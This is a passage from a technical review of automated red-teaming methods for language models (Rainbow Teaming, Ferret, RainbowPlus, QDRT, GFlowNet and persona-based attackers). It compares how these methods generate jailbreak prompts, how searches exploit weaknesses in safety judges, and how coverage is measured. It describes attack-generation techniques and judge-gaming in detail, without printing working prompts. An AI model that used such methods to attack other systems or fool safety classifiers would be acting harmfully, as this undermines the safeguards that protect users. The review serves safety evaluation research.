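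The pairwise judge did no better on Llama 2. The gap between the two evaluators is 22 points, the same as for Llama Guard 2, even though Mistral made all the choices between candidates. This counts against the view that comparisons protect against reward hacking. However, Llama Guard 2 still had some influence on this archive and may have contributed to the gap, since it filtered the candidates, supplied the fitness values used to find weak cells and determined which iteration the team reported.

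The reward model had the most consistent results, even though it works by scoring. The two studies suggest that letting one classifier both choose the prompts and measure their success is riskier than scoring itself, whether or not the classifier gives scores.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. The gap between 95% and 91% is about four prompts, and the team reports no repeated runs. Compared with using the judge alone, combining it with Llama Guard 2 looks much better on Llama 2 and worse on Llama 3, so it's hard to say whether the combination helps.

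Some of the disagreement again comes from the evaluators' different standards of harm. When Llama Guard 2 picked the candidates, it marked all ten prompts seeking specialized advice as successful on Llama 3, while GPT-4 marked two. When the reward model picked them, Llama Guard 2 marked nine and GPT-4 marked eight. The reward model seems to have been better than Llama Guard 2 or the pairwise judge at finding prompts that meet both standards.

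The abstract of *Ferret* reports a 95% success rate and a 46% improvement over the baseline. The improvement is in percentage points, up from 49% for plain Rainbow Teaming on Llama 2 with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The category filter alone accounts for 40 of those points, and the reward model and extra candidates add the other six. With GPT-4 as the judge, plain Rainbow Teaming already reached 92% on Llama 2 and 90% on Llama 3, so Ferret's 95% and 89% are no clear improvement. Ferret's main achievement was to keep prompts in the right risk category without lowering the success rate, which fell to around 80% under GPT-4 when the filter was used alone.

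### Model size, number of candidates and time saved

Larger reward models worked better. The highest success rate, measured with Llama Guard 2, was 84% for a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, 89% and 90% for two with between 2 and 3 billion, and 95% for the standard one with 8 billion. The middle-sized models kept up with the standard one at first but levelled off earlier. If the target was Llama 2-chat 7B, as the 95% suggests, the smallest reward model did worse than Rainbow Teaming with the filter, which reached 89% from one candidate per iteration, so extra candidates are of little use when the reward model ranks them poorly.

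The team also varied the number of candidates from one to five. With three or more, the success rate rose faster at the start, but the larger settings all ended near 94%, so the extra candidates mainly saved time.

To measure the saving, the team recorded how many minutes Ferret with the reward model and Rainbow Teaming with the category filter took to reach various success rates. These are the lowest and highest rates for each evaluator:

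| Evaluator | Success rate | Rainbow Teaming with filter | Ferret | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 75% | 202 min | 112 min | 45% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90% | 352 min | 299 min | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55% | 176 min | 58 min | 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70% | 421 min | 74 min | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 176 min | 73 min | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 440 min | 416 min | 5% |

With Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4, Ferret's lead shrinks as the archives fill. At the highest rates, it saved 53 minutes with Llama Guard 2 and 24 minutes with GPT-4. These times cover the search but not the preparation of the reward model. Collecting 24,000 pairs at five per iteration takes at least 4,800 iterations with five candidates each, more than twice the 2,000 iterations in a main run. The reward model saves time overall only if a developer reuses it for many searches.

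The table also shows how the archives score with a classifier that neither search used, a test that is rarely reported. For each evaluator, the team set the highest rate at the last 5-point step that both methods reached. That was 70% with Llama Guard 3, so at least one method never reached 75%, whereas both passed 90% with Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 3 uses a somewhat different list of risks, which may explain part of the drop, but a success rate can evidently depend a great deal on the classifier version.

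### RainbowPlus and its claim to be faster

Dang and colleagues use only scores. In RainbowPlus, the fitness of a prompt x′ is

f(x′) = P(judge labels the target's response "unsafe") = 1 − P(judge labels it "safe").

The judge is Llama Guard 3 1B, a small language model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Each score is independent of the other candidates and of the cell's current contents, so the judge can process all 20 candidates of an iteration in parallel.

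The team claims that this reduces the computation needed for judging from Θ(M²N) to Θ(MN), where N is the number of cells and M is the number of prompts to add to each. Θ describes how the computation grows, so doubling M would double it instead of quadrupling it.

The proof in the appendix does not compare RainbowPlus with Rainbow Teaming. It uses a hypothetical method called Multi-Prompt Rainbow, which keeps many prompts in each cell and admits a new one only if it beats all of them in separate comparisons. Every cell starts with one prompt. Adding a second takes one comparison, adding a third takes two, and so on up to M. For N cells, the total is

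N × (1 + 2 + … + M) = N × M(M + 1)/2.

With 100 cells and 20 new prompts per cell, this comes to 21,000 comparisons. RainbowPlus needs 2,000 evaluations, one for each candidate.

The original Rainbow Teaming compares each candidate with a single elite, however long the search has been running. It makes 2,000 comparisons for 2,000 candidates, so the number of comparisons is already Θ(MN). Each comparison uses four votes, which requires 8,000 calls to the judge in total. Reducing this to 2,000 calls would save a constant factor of four, regardless of M.

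Even the hypothetical method needs a quadratic number of comparisons only if it repeats ones whose results are already known. If the judge's preferences are consistent, a candidate that beats the best prompt in the cell also beats all the others, so the search only has to store the best prompt and compare each new candidate with it.

A more practical advantage of RainbowPlus is its smaller judge, a 1-billion-parameter classifier that takes far less compute to run than the 70-billion-parameter model in the original Rainbow Teaming. RainbowPlus scores candidates separately, as two of Ferret's scorers had done the year before.

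### When the search judge and the evaluator are related

RainbowPlus uses the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to judge candidates during the search and the 8-billion-parameter version to measure final success rates. Given the earlier experiments with Llama Guard, the search may have learned to exploit the classifier.

The larger model rejected between 12% and 29% of the stored prompts on average, depending on the target, and in one run against Gemma 2 9B it accepted only 40%. If the two models made identical judgements, it would have accepted nearly all of them, because each prompt had to pass the threshold to enter the archive. So the success rates aren't circular in the way that Ferret's 100% was. The entrance test also applies less selection pressure than keeping only the highest-scoring prompt, since a prompt that scores 0.65 stays in the archive alongside one that scores 0.99.

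The larger model can correct some of the smaller one's mistakes, but it probably shares others, because both come from one family and were trained for the same task with the same definitions of harm. The RainbowPlus variant that keeps the highest-scoring prompt in each cell is the most exposed to these shared mistakes, because it selects for the small classifier's confidence, and it also has the highest success rates. The small model's confidence clearly predicts the large model's verdict, but this could be because the higher-scoring responses are more harmful or because they contain more of what misleads both models.

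The comparison with Rainbow Teaming also favours RainbowPlus, which selected its prompts with a model closely related to the evaluator, while the baseline used each target as its own judge. A fairer test would score both archives with GPT-4 or have people read a sample from each. The team reports neither, so the size of any reward hacking in RainbowPlus is unknown. In Ferret's experiments, archives that scored 100% with Llama Guard 2 scored between 76% and 78% with GPT-4. RainbowPlus's drop could be smaller because its selection was weaker and its evaluator was different.

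### Checks by people

Human labels are one remedy, and the Rainbow Teaming experiments include two sets. In the check on 100 responses, GPT-4 (81%) and Llama Guard (78%) agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other (83%). The responses came from archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and 70B, with and without the safety system prompt, so some came from fairly resistant targets.

Some of that agreement is luck, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures that correct for it. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

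κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People marked 70% of the responses as unsafe, and Llama Guard marked 77%. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed in 0.70 × 0.77 + 0.30 × 0.23 = 61% of cases. They actually agreed in 78%, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.44. The same calculation gives about 0.56 for people and GPT-4 and 0.60 for people with each other. By this measure, Llama Guard looks noticeably worse than GPT-4, though 100 responses are too few to be sure of the difference.

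The labellers marked each response as safe or unsafe rather than choosing between two responses, so this check supports the evaluators' reliability but has little bearing on the judge used in the search.

In the cybersecurity experiment, automatic success rates of 100% fell to between 80% and 94% under expert review. For the automatic judgement, Llama 2-chat 70B analysed each response and CodeLlama 34B then labelled it malicious or benign, rather than giving a preference.

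A verdict with two values is the coarsest possible score. Once a cell holds a prompt whose response the judge labels malicious, no later prompt can score higher. For each of the larger targets, the experts rejected about 20 of 100 prompts, but the score could not identify these cells as needing more work. Because the final evaluation followed the same procedure as the judge, the 100% mostly shows that the search had finished. Ferret's archives show the same pattern, with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

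### Recent evidence on safety judges

Most of the systems above rely on judge accuracy measured on ordinary responses, but attacks change how responses look. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of a model's outputs could raise the share of harmful responses a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the outputs to deceive the judge, some judges classified every harmful one as safe.

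This matters when one axis of the grid is attack style, because a target that receives a role-play prompt or one in dialect may well respond in the same style. If the judge misses more harm in some styles than in others, the target will look safer than it is across whole columns of the archive, and a developer could wrongly conclude that it resists those attacks.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Different judges also often disagreed about the same input. Ferret's results for specialized advice are consistent with these findings and suggest particular caution with that row of the grid.

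Developers also can't easily fix a judge by giving it better instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges on human-labelled data in five languages and found that they mostly applied their existing definition of unsafe content, even when told to use a different one. Rainbow Teaming depends on such instructions, because Samvelyan and colleagues added four risk categories to Llama Guard's own and wrote descriptions for them. If Llama Guard behaved like those judges, its verdicts in the added categories may have followed its training more than the new descriptions.

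The most worrying results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench. They first ran the responses through another judge, StrongREJECT, and gave people only those that it had flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of these, or 22%, as really harmful. (The paper attaches the 22% to the harmless responses, but its counts show the reverse.)

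On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges were right only slightly more than half the time. HarmBench's classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful didn't fix this.

Most failed attacks end in a plain refusal, which a judge recognises easily. The StrongREJECT step had removed nearly all of these, so the experiment tested judges on the hard cases, and its figures don't show that safety judges are useless in general. An archive also consists of hard cases, since its prompts are there because an automatic judge found their responses harmful. The experiment therefore resembles the evaluation of a finished archive more closely than a test on ordinary responses does.

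Agreement between judges was a poor guide to whether they agreed with people. For several of the requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people, and averaging their scores didn't help much. The frequent agreement between two sizes of Llama Guard 3 on RainbowPlus's prompts is therefore weaker evidence that their judgments are right. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the agreement between Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 on Ferret's prompts.

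The study included an attack that uses a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts, and Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. People's ratings of the flagged responses did not rise consistently during optimisation. The StrongREJECT step may partly explain this, since it removed most of the early refusals that would have made progress visible.

To correct a success rate, the researchers multiply it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In the cybersecurity archives, for example, a reported 100% with a precision of 80% becomes 80%. Against Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N makes many attempts, as does a quality-diversity search, and each attempt is another chance for the judge to flag a harmless response by mistake.

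The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, five give an 83% chance that the target has failed at least once. Rainbow Teaming and Ferret finish with one prompt per cell, so most of their cells depend on a single verdict. RainbowPlus stores dozens per cell, which could make its claims about each cell much more reliable. However, the calculation assumes independent errors, and if a cell is full of near-copies, a judge that is wrong about one is probably wrong about the rest.

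## Attackers that are trained or given personas

In Rainbow Teaming, the mutator and its instructions stay the same throughout the search, and only the archive stores what is learned about the target. A developer who wants another hundred attacks has to run the search again and query the target for each candidate.

The alternative is to train the model that writes the attacks. The attacker stores what it learns about the target in its weights, so after training it can write new prompts without querying the target. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable-GFlowNet* that archive searches often struggle to find highly harmful attacks because they rely on a frozen model's ability to follow instructions. Later teams got lower success rates from Rainbow Teaming with a 7B mutator, which is consistent with this argument.

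Training also brings back a problem with reinforcement learning, which narrows the range of attacks when success is the only reward. Each trained attacker therefore needs a definition of variety, and these definitions differ widely.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, change what the attacker is trained to do. It should not find the prompt with the highest reward but write every prompt x with a probability proportional to its reward:

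π(x) = R(x) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. A model trained this way is called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. If there were only two prompts, with rewards of 0.90 and 0.89, the attacker would write the first 50.3% of the time and the second 49.7%. Variety here means covering every prompt that earns a reward, and the training needs no separate measure of it.

The reward combines harm and readability. For a single response from the target, it is

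R(x) = P(unsafe)^(1/β) × P_ref(x)^(1/γ)

where P_ref(x) is the probability that the untrained attacker would write the prompt, which is very low for gibberish. The constants β and γ set how much each part counts. Suppose that two equally readable prompts have unsafe probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. With β = 1, the attacker should write the first three times as often. With β = 0.1, it should write the first 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as often, and most of the variety is gone.

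Lee and colleagues found these constants hard to tune, so they added a second stage. They collected all the prompts from training that passed thresholds for both harm and readability, then retrained the original model to imitate them, weighting every prompt equally. Against Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, this raised the share of prompts that drew a toxic response from 12% to 85%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98% on the same model with almost identical prompts. Against ten other models, its prompts worked on Mistral 7B and failed completely on the other nine, while the two-stage GFlowNet prompts worked between 23% and 77% of the time.

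Summing the rewards of all possible prompts is infeasible, so training has to estimate the total, Z. Kwon and colleagues blame errors in this estimate for unstable training and for attackers that keep producing the same few prompts. They avoid estimating Z by comparing prompts in pairs. If π(x) = R(x)/Z, then π(x₁)/π(x₂) must equal R(x₁)/R(x₂), and Z cancels. Together with filters for noisy rewards and gibberish, this raised the number of unique attacks from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92%.

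### How Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming trains its attackers

Wang and colleagues object that two prompts can differ in wording or meaning without being different kinds of attack. Their system, QDRT (June 2025), keeps the GFlowNet training but gives the attacker one of the grid's 154 cells to aim for. The training runs as follows:

1. Label the starting data. The target responds to each seed prompt, and classifiers assign the prompt a risk category and an attack style.
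2. Fine-tune the attacker. It receives an instruction that names and describes a risk and a style, and learns to write the seed prompts that carry those labels. The attacker is GPT-2, a model from 2019 that is far weaker than any of the mutators in the archive searches.
3. Divide the styles among four copies of the attacker. Each copy gets two or three styles, combined with all 14 risks, because a style usually carries over easily from one risk to another.
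4. Train each copy by reinforcement learning. It draws a cell from its share and writes a prompt for it, the target responds, and the classifiers compute the reward.
5. Redistribute the styles every 400 steps. The copies take turns, and each claims the remaining style that it currently writes most often.

The last rule depends on how often a copy writes in a style, so a copy could be assigned a style even if its attacks in that style work poorly.

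For a requested risk c and style s, the reward is

r(c, s, x) = P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × P(unsafe | x, y)

averaged over the target's responses y. Suppose that the request is for a privacy violation through role play. A prompt with probabilities of 0.9 for the risk, 0.8 for the style and 0.95 for an unsafe response earns 0.68. If an equally harmful prompt is written in slang instead, and the probability of role play is only 0.05, it earns 0.04. The attacker gains almost nothing from a harmful prompt of the wrong kind.

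QDRT uses its archive as a replay buffer, a store of past prompts that the attackers learn from again, whereas Rainbow Teaming uses its archive to supply parents for mutation. Each cell in QDRT's archive holds many prompts. Once a cell is full, a new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. About half of the training uses stored prompts, favoring those with the highest scores.

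The buffer sorts prompts by the classifiers' labels, so a prompt meant as role play but labeled as slang becomes a training example for the copy responsible for slang.

### What QDRT achieved

The main experiments used three open models from 2024 as targets. The team first enlarged the seed data with PAIR, which refines one attack at a time. The table gives each attacker's QD-Score, which can't exceed 154 on this grid, with its coverage in brackets.

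| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only, no cell requested | 52 (60%) | 52 (69%) | 80 (73%) |
| Fine-tuned only, cell requested | 64 (75%) | 66 (83%) | 101 (82%) |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64 (58%) | 64 (58%) | 81 (68%) |
| GFlowNet | 80 (74%) | 77 (75%) | 101 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102 (96%) | 94 (98%) | 130 (98%) |

The paper's headline gains of 25.97% in QD-Score and 27.63% in coverage match QDRT's average relative improvements over the GFlowNet attacker on these three targets.

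Nearly all of the gain comes from reaching more cells. Dividing each QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives the average unsafe probability of the best prompt in a cell. On Llama, this average is 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for the GFlowNet attacker. The corresponding figures are 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen. QDRT did well to keep its average close to the GFlowNet attacker's while filling cells that attacker never reached, since those cells are probably harder.

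Ordinary reinforcement learning shows the narrowing again. On all three targets, it covered fewer cells than the fine-tuned model it started from.

Much of QDRT's lead over the GFlowNet attacker may come from the simplest part of its method, telling the attacker which cell to aim for. The attacker in the table's second row was told this but was only fine-tuned, and it covered at least as many cells as the GFlowNet attacker on every target. The GFlowNet attacker started from the fine-tuned version without requested cells, while the description of QDRT implies that it started from the version with them. If so, QDRT led by 12 points on Llama, 14 on Gemma and 21 on Qwen before reinforcement learning began, and by 22, 17 and 29 at the end.

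Rainbow Teaming scored between 32 and 60, and Ruby Teaming between 46 and 75. These two searches started from the raw seed data, which covered 11% to 13% of the cells, while the trained attackers had the PAIR data, which covered 32% to 37%. Running Rainbow Teaming from the PAIR data would have made the comparison fairer.

In an ablation on three smaller target models, the parts of QDRT were added one at a time. Several attackers did better than one, adding the archive helped further, and so did requesting and rewarding specific cells. The full version, which also redistributes the styles, scored highest.

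The number of specialists seems to matter less. On Gemma 2 9B, the QD-Score was 91 with two attackers, 94 with four and 100 with eight, all well above the GFlowNet attacker's 77. Redistributing the styles every 200 or 800 steps instead of every 400 lowered the score to 87 or 89. The team didn't test using only one attacker for all the cells, which would show whether specialists are needed.

Training took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for each of the other two reinforcement-learning methods. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to running the attackers in parallel, since all the methods made the same number of evaluations.

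The team also tried the prompts found against Gemma 2 9B on five other models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. QDRT's prompts again scored highest. The 2026 revision has no experiment that uses the attacks for safety training, so it doesn't show whether the wider coverage leads to a safer model.

A more serious gap is that Llama Guard 3 is used both to reward the attackers and to score the results. The later check with a second judge covered only the attack styles. In one of the paper's examples, the printed part of the target's response reads like a plan for a children's workshop on creativity and social media, yet its toxicity score is 0.998. Llama Guard also takes the prompt as input, so the prompt's wording may have raised the score. Many of the example prompts are barely coherent, as one might expect from GPT-2, and a target can hardly comply with a request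 that makes no sense. Human ratings of a few hundred responses would show how common such cases are.

The evaluation also gives little evidence of how well a trained attacker produces new attacks on demand, which is its main attraction. QD-Score and coverage count the best prompt in each cell, regardless of how many attempts it took. The paper doesn't report how often a finished attacker, given a target cell, writes a working prompt that belongs in it.

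### Rewarding variety without a grid

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method from OpenAI that defines variety in two ways. A language model first generates many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal, and earns more if an attempt differs in style from its own earlier ones. To isolate style, the method removes the part of each prompt's embedding that reflects the goals, then computes

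R_div = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt).

Against GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time, but the average distance between its prompts was only 0.02. The curiosity reward of Hong and colleagues had a 69% success rate and an average distance of 0.08, with large differences between runs. OpenAI's full method had a 79% success rate and an average distance of 0.14.

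However, the attackers mostly didn't follow the goals they were given. The success rates above count any violation that OpenAI's moderation tool detects. When judged by each goal's own test, the attackers trained to make several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. The reward helps explain this. It averages the goal's test with the moderation score, so an attacker that doesn't follow the goal can still get half of this part of the reward. QDRT's reward multiplies its parts, so the same attacker would get almost nothing. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying the two scores as an option.

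*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats harm as a threshold instead of something to maximise. Once the attacks are harmful enough on average, the attacker can increase its reward only by using new word sequences and by writing prompts that differ more in meaning from the 16 most similar earlier ones. The curiosity reward instead uses the average distance from all earlier prompts. After 10,000 prompts, one more hardly changes that average, so an attacker can keep repeating the same unusual prompt and still get the reward.

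In an experiment against a chat model based on GPT-2, DiveR-CT and the curiosity reward both had success rates of about 87%. DiveR-CT's attacks were more varied in wording, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.57, but only slightly more varied in meaning, with average distances of 0.38 and 0.36. DiveR-CT's success rate also fell less when the team rescored the attacks with a classifier not used in training. This fits the idea that an attacker is less likely to exploit the classifier's errors if it stops maximizing its score.

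Both teams object that people have to design Rainbow Teaming's categories, but neither compared its method with Rainbow Teaming. These studies share the curiosity reward as a baseline. It succeeded 87% of the time in DiveR-CT's main experiment and 69% in OpenAI's, but found no working attacks on Gemma 2B or Llama 2 7B in Lee and colleagues' tests. The targets and settings differed, so the published numbers can't be used to rank these methods.

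### Giving the mutator a persona

Changing an attacker's instructions also changes what it writes, and takes less compute than training it. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim et al., 2025) adds a description of a person to RainbowPlus, and the mutator has to rewrite each prompt as this person would think and communicate. The grid keeps its two axes, so prompts from different personas end up in the same cells.

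The team wrote four personas by hand. Two are experts in manipulation (a political strategist and a historian who defends revisionist views), and two are ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). Each has a name, an age, an occupation and a list of traits.

The system can also generate personas during the search. For each prompt, a language model invents a new persona, either an expert or an ordinary user, and a judge model rates how well it and the current persona each suit the prompt, from 0 to 1. The search keeps the persona with the higher rating, or the new one if they tie. The rating is only a prediction, since the judge doesn't see whether a persona's earlier attacks worked.

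To measure variety, the team introduced two "mutation distances". Each starts with the difference between the embedding of a successful prompt and that of a reference prompt, which is either the most similar failed prompt or the seed:

v = Em(successful prompt) − Em(reference prompt)

The distance is the average gap between these difference vectors over all pairs of successful prompts. In a two-dimensional example, one attack moves from a seed at (0, 0) to (1, 0), and another moves from a seed at (5, 5) to (6, 5). Both difference vectors are (1, 0), so the distance is zero, even though the prompts are on different topics. If the second attack had moved to (5, 6), its vector would be (0, 1) and the distance would be about 1.41. The measure is meant to capture variety in the changes rather than in the topics. It works less well when the most similar failed prompt is on another topic, because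 the difference then includes the change of topic.

The paper's abstract reports improvements in success rate of up to 144.1%, a relative gain for one persona on one target. With GPT-4o as the target, RainbowPlus succeeded in 11% of its attempts, and in 28% when the mutator wrote as the revisionist historian. In 2,000 attempts, these rates give roughly 220 and 560 successes. GPT-4o also served as mutator and judge. The rates count every attempt, so they are much lower than those for RainbowPlus's stored prompts, which have already passed a test.

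The historian persona may succeed because it pushes every prompt toward historical framing, which was already working. RainbowPlus has an attack style that places a request in the past, and even without a persona, the words most typical of its successful prompts included "historical" and "era". The variety of wording fell from 0.61 to 0.51 (higher is more varied).

### Which persona gains hold up

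*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six targets: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The GPT-4o figures are the same as in the first paper, so the new evidence comes from the other five models.

| Persona | Success, GPT-4o | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success, average of six | Variety of wording, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
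| None (RainbowPlus) | 11% | 18% | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 22% | 21% | 0.55 |
| Revisionist historian | 28% | 21% | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14% | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 25% | 22% | 0.63 |
| Generated users | 15% | 15% | 16% | 0.67 |

The historian's average gain is 68%, less than half the headline figure, and on the two Gemini models it is only 3 percentage points. Still, both handwritten experts raised the success rate on all six targets. Generated experts raised it on five and left it unchanged on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, they also made the wording more varied.

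In the first paper, every persona added to RainbowPlus raised the success rate on GPT-4o. But across the six targets, the two handwritten ordinary-user personas had slightly lower average success rates than RainbowPlus alone, and generated user personas had about the same. The generated personas did make the wording more varied on every target.

Personas don't replace the grid's instructions. When the team removed the rewrites for risk and style and kept only the generated personas, the variety of wording fell sharply, to 0.10 on Qwen2.5 72B and 0.09 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

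Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives raise the success rate, while everyday details make the prompts more varied. Their experiments can't isolate these effects, because the expert descriptions also list skills such as psychological manipulation and spreading misinformation. Giving the mutator the same list of skills without a persona would show whether the persona itself matters.

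For the 2026 paper, 11 people who test AI systems professionally also wrote their own personas. Ten of them wrote about themselves at least once, usually mentioning hobbies and background. When they wrote in the third person, they tended to describe skills and were more willing to push toward harmful content. One participant said that writing "I" felt too close and they kept pulling back.

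## What the methods report on coverage

Papers on quality-diversity red-teaming measure the variety of their attacks in different ways. Some count the filled cells in the archive's grid, while others add up fitness over the grid, compare success between risk categories, or check how many words the prompts share. The same archive can score high on one measure and low on another. Success rates are also hard to compare, since published figures for Rainbow Teaming alone run from under 3% to 98%.

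### A four-cell example

Wang and colleagues give formulas for two of the measures. Let B be the set of all cells and R the set of archived prompts, one for each filled cell. If r(x, y) is the probability that the target's response y to prompt x is unsafe, then

Coverage = |R| / |B|

QD-Score = Σ r(x, y), over all x in R.

Suppose a grid has four cells. Three hold prompts with fitness 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the fourth is empty. Coverage is 75%, and the QD-Score is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8, out of a possible 4. If an evaluator counts a response as unsafe when the prompt's fitness is above 0.5, two of the three prompts succeed, so the success rate is 67%. The share of all four cells that hold a successful prompt is only 50%. These two percentages are equal when the grid is full.

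Very different archives can have the same QD-Score:

| Fitness in the four cells | Coverage | QD-Score | Success rate | Cells with a successful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, empty | 75% | 1.8 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.9, 0.9, empty, empty | 50% | 1.8 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 100% | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |

The last row is extreme, but middling scores are common. When RainbowPlus tested different thresholds, the search stored 210 prompts at a threshold of 0.2 and 102 at 0.8, so roughly half of the prompts that scored above 0.2 probably scored between 0.2 and 0.8.

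Wang and colleagues also plot an archive profile, the share of archived prompts that score above each possible threshold. In the first row, two of the three prompts pass a threshold of 0.5 and one passes 0.85. The profile distinguishes the three archives, which the QD-Score can't do. The team leaves out the highest score in the archive, another common measure in quality-diversity research, because it is close to 1 once a single attack works.

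### Grids that start full

Coverage is informative only if a cell can stay empty. Rainbow Teaming's safety search accepts any prompt into an empty cell, so with enough iterations, coverage reaches 100% against any target model, no matter how safe it is.

Some searches start at 100% coverage. *RedTWIZ* (2025), a system that attacks models over several turns of conversation, includes an adaptation of Ferret that mainly tries to obtain malicious code. Its grid has ten malicious categories and ten attack styles. The search first fills the grid with prompts from an existing dataset and sets the fitness of each to zero, so it starts with 100% coverage and a QD-Score of 0.

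QDRT places prompts with classifiers, so cells can stay empty, but a filled cell can hold a prompt that fails. On Gemma 2 9B, the raw starting prompts cover 12% of QDRT's 154 cells, or about 18, with a QD-Score of 2.2. The best prompts in those cells therefore have an average fitness of about 0.12, so most of the cells contain no prompt that works.

RainbowPlus comes closest to making a filled cell meaningful, because a prompt must score above 0.6 to enter. But Dang and colleagues report how many prompts are stored, not how many cells they occupy. Many cells could be empty even with an average of 81 prompts per cell on Llama 3.1 8B. The one-prompt-per-cell success rates don't show how many cells are filled either, because a cell where every attempt failed has no prompt to count.

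### The question-answering experiment

Rainbow Teaming's search for trivia questions that the target answers wrongly is a better test of coverage. The grid's three axes (topic, question word and length) make 400 cells, although the paper's table of settings gives an archive size of 100. The search started from 256 questions in TriviaQA, a public quiz dataset, which were too few to fill the grid.

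Length is the hardest dimension to cover. The mutator is only told to lengthen or shorten the question, so the result may miss the intended range. The search presumably assigns each question to a cell by its actual length, since otherwise it would soon fill every cell it requested. The shortest range is 24 to about 31 characters, roughly the length of "What is the capital of Peru?"

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with a No Stepping Stones baseline, which writes each question from scratch:

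| | Coverage | Mean fitness | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 97% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| No stepping stones | 90% | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Rainbow Teaming left about 12 of the 400 cells empty. The other version left about 40 empty, mostly those for short questions. A plausible reason is that a language model rarely writes a very short trivia question unprompted but can shorten an existing one over several steps.

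The advantage is larger than the coverage figures suggest. Successful questions have fitness 1 and the others 0.1, so if s is the share of archived questions that succeed, then

mean fitness = s + 0.1 × (1 − s).

For a mean of 0.91, s is 90%, and for 0.79 it is 77%. Multiplying by coverage gives the share of all cells that hold a successful question, 87% for Rainbow Teaming and 69% without stepping stones. The gap is 18 points, compared with 7 points for coverage. (If the published means count empty cells as zero, the shares are 90% and 78%.)

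The 97% coverage figure depends partly on questions being assigned to the right topics. A program can measure length, but the paper describes no check that a question assigned to food and cooking is about food.

### Evenness across risk categories

A search can have a good overall success rate and still fail completely in some categories. Toh and colleagues therefore compare Ruby Teaming with Rainbow Teaming on two indices from ecology, where researchers use them to describe how evenly a habitat's animals are spread over species. Let nᵢ be the number of successful prompts in risk category i, N the total number of successful prompts and S the number of categories. Shannon's evenness index is

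SEI = −Σ (nᵢ/N) × ln(nᵢ/N) / ln S

and Simpson's diversity index is

SDI = 1 − Σ (nᵢ/N)².

A category without successes adds nothing to either sum but still counts towards S. The grid has 11 risk categories with ten cells each, so a success rate of 0.4 in a category means four successful prompts:

| Risk category | Rainbow Teaming | Ruby Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 4 | 4 |
| Non-violent crimes | 9 | 9 |
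| Sex-related crimes | 8 | 9 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0 | 0 |
| Specialized advice | 0 | 7 |
| Privacy | 3 | 9 |
| Intellectual property | 8 | 8 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 9 | 9 |
| Hate | 5 | 8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8 | 10 |
| Sexual content | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 59 | 81 |

The numerator of the Shannon evenness formula is 2.139 for Rainbow Teaming and 2.281 for Ruby Teaming. Dividing each by ln 11 (2.398) gives evenness scores of 0.89 and 0.95, which match the published values.

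Most of the difference comes from one category, specialized advice. If Rainbow Teaming had seven successes there, with all else unchanged, its evenness would be 0.94.

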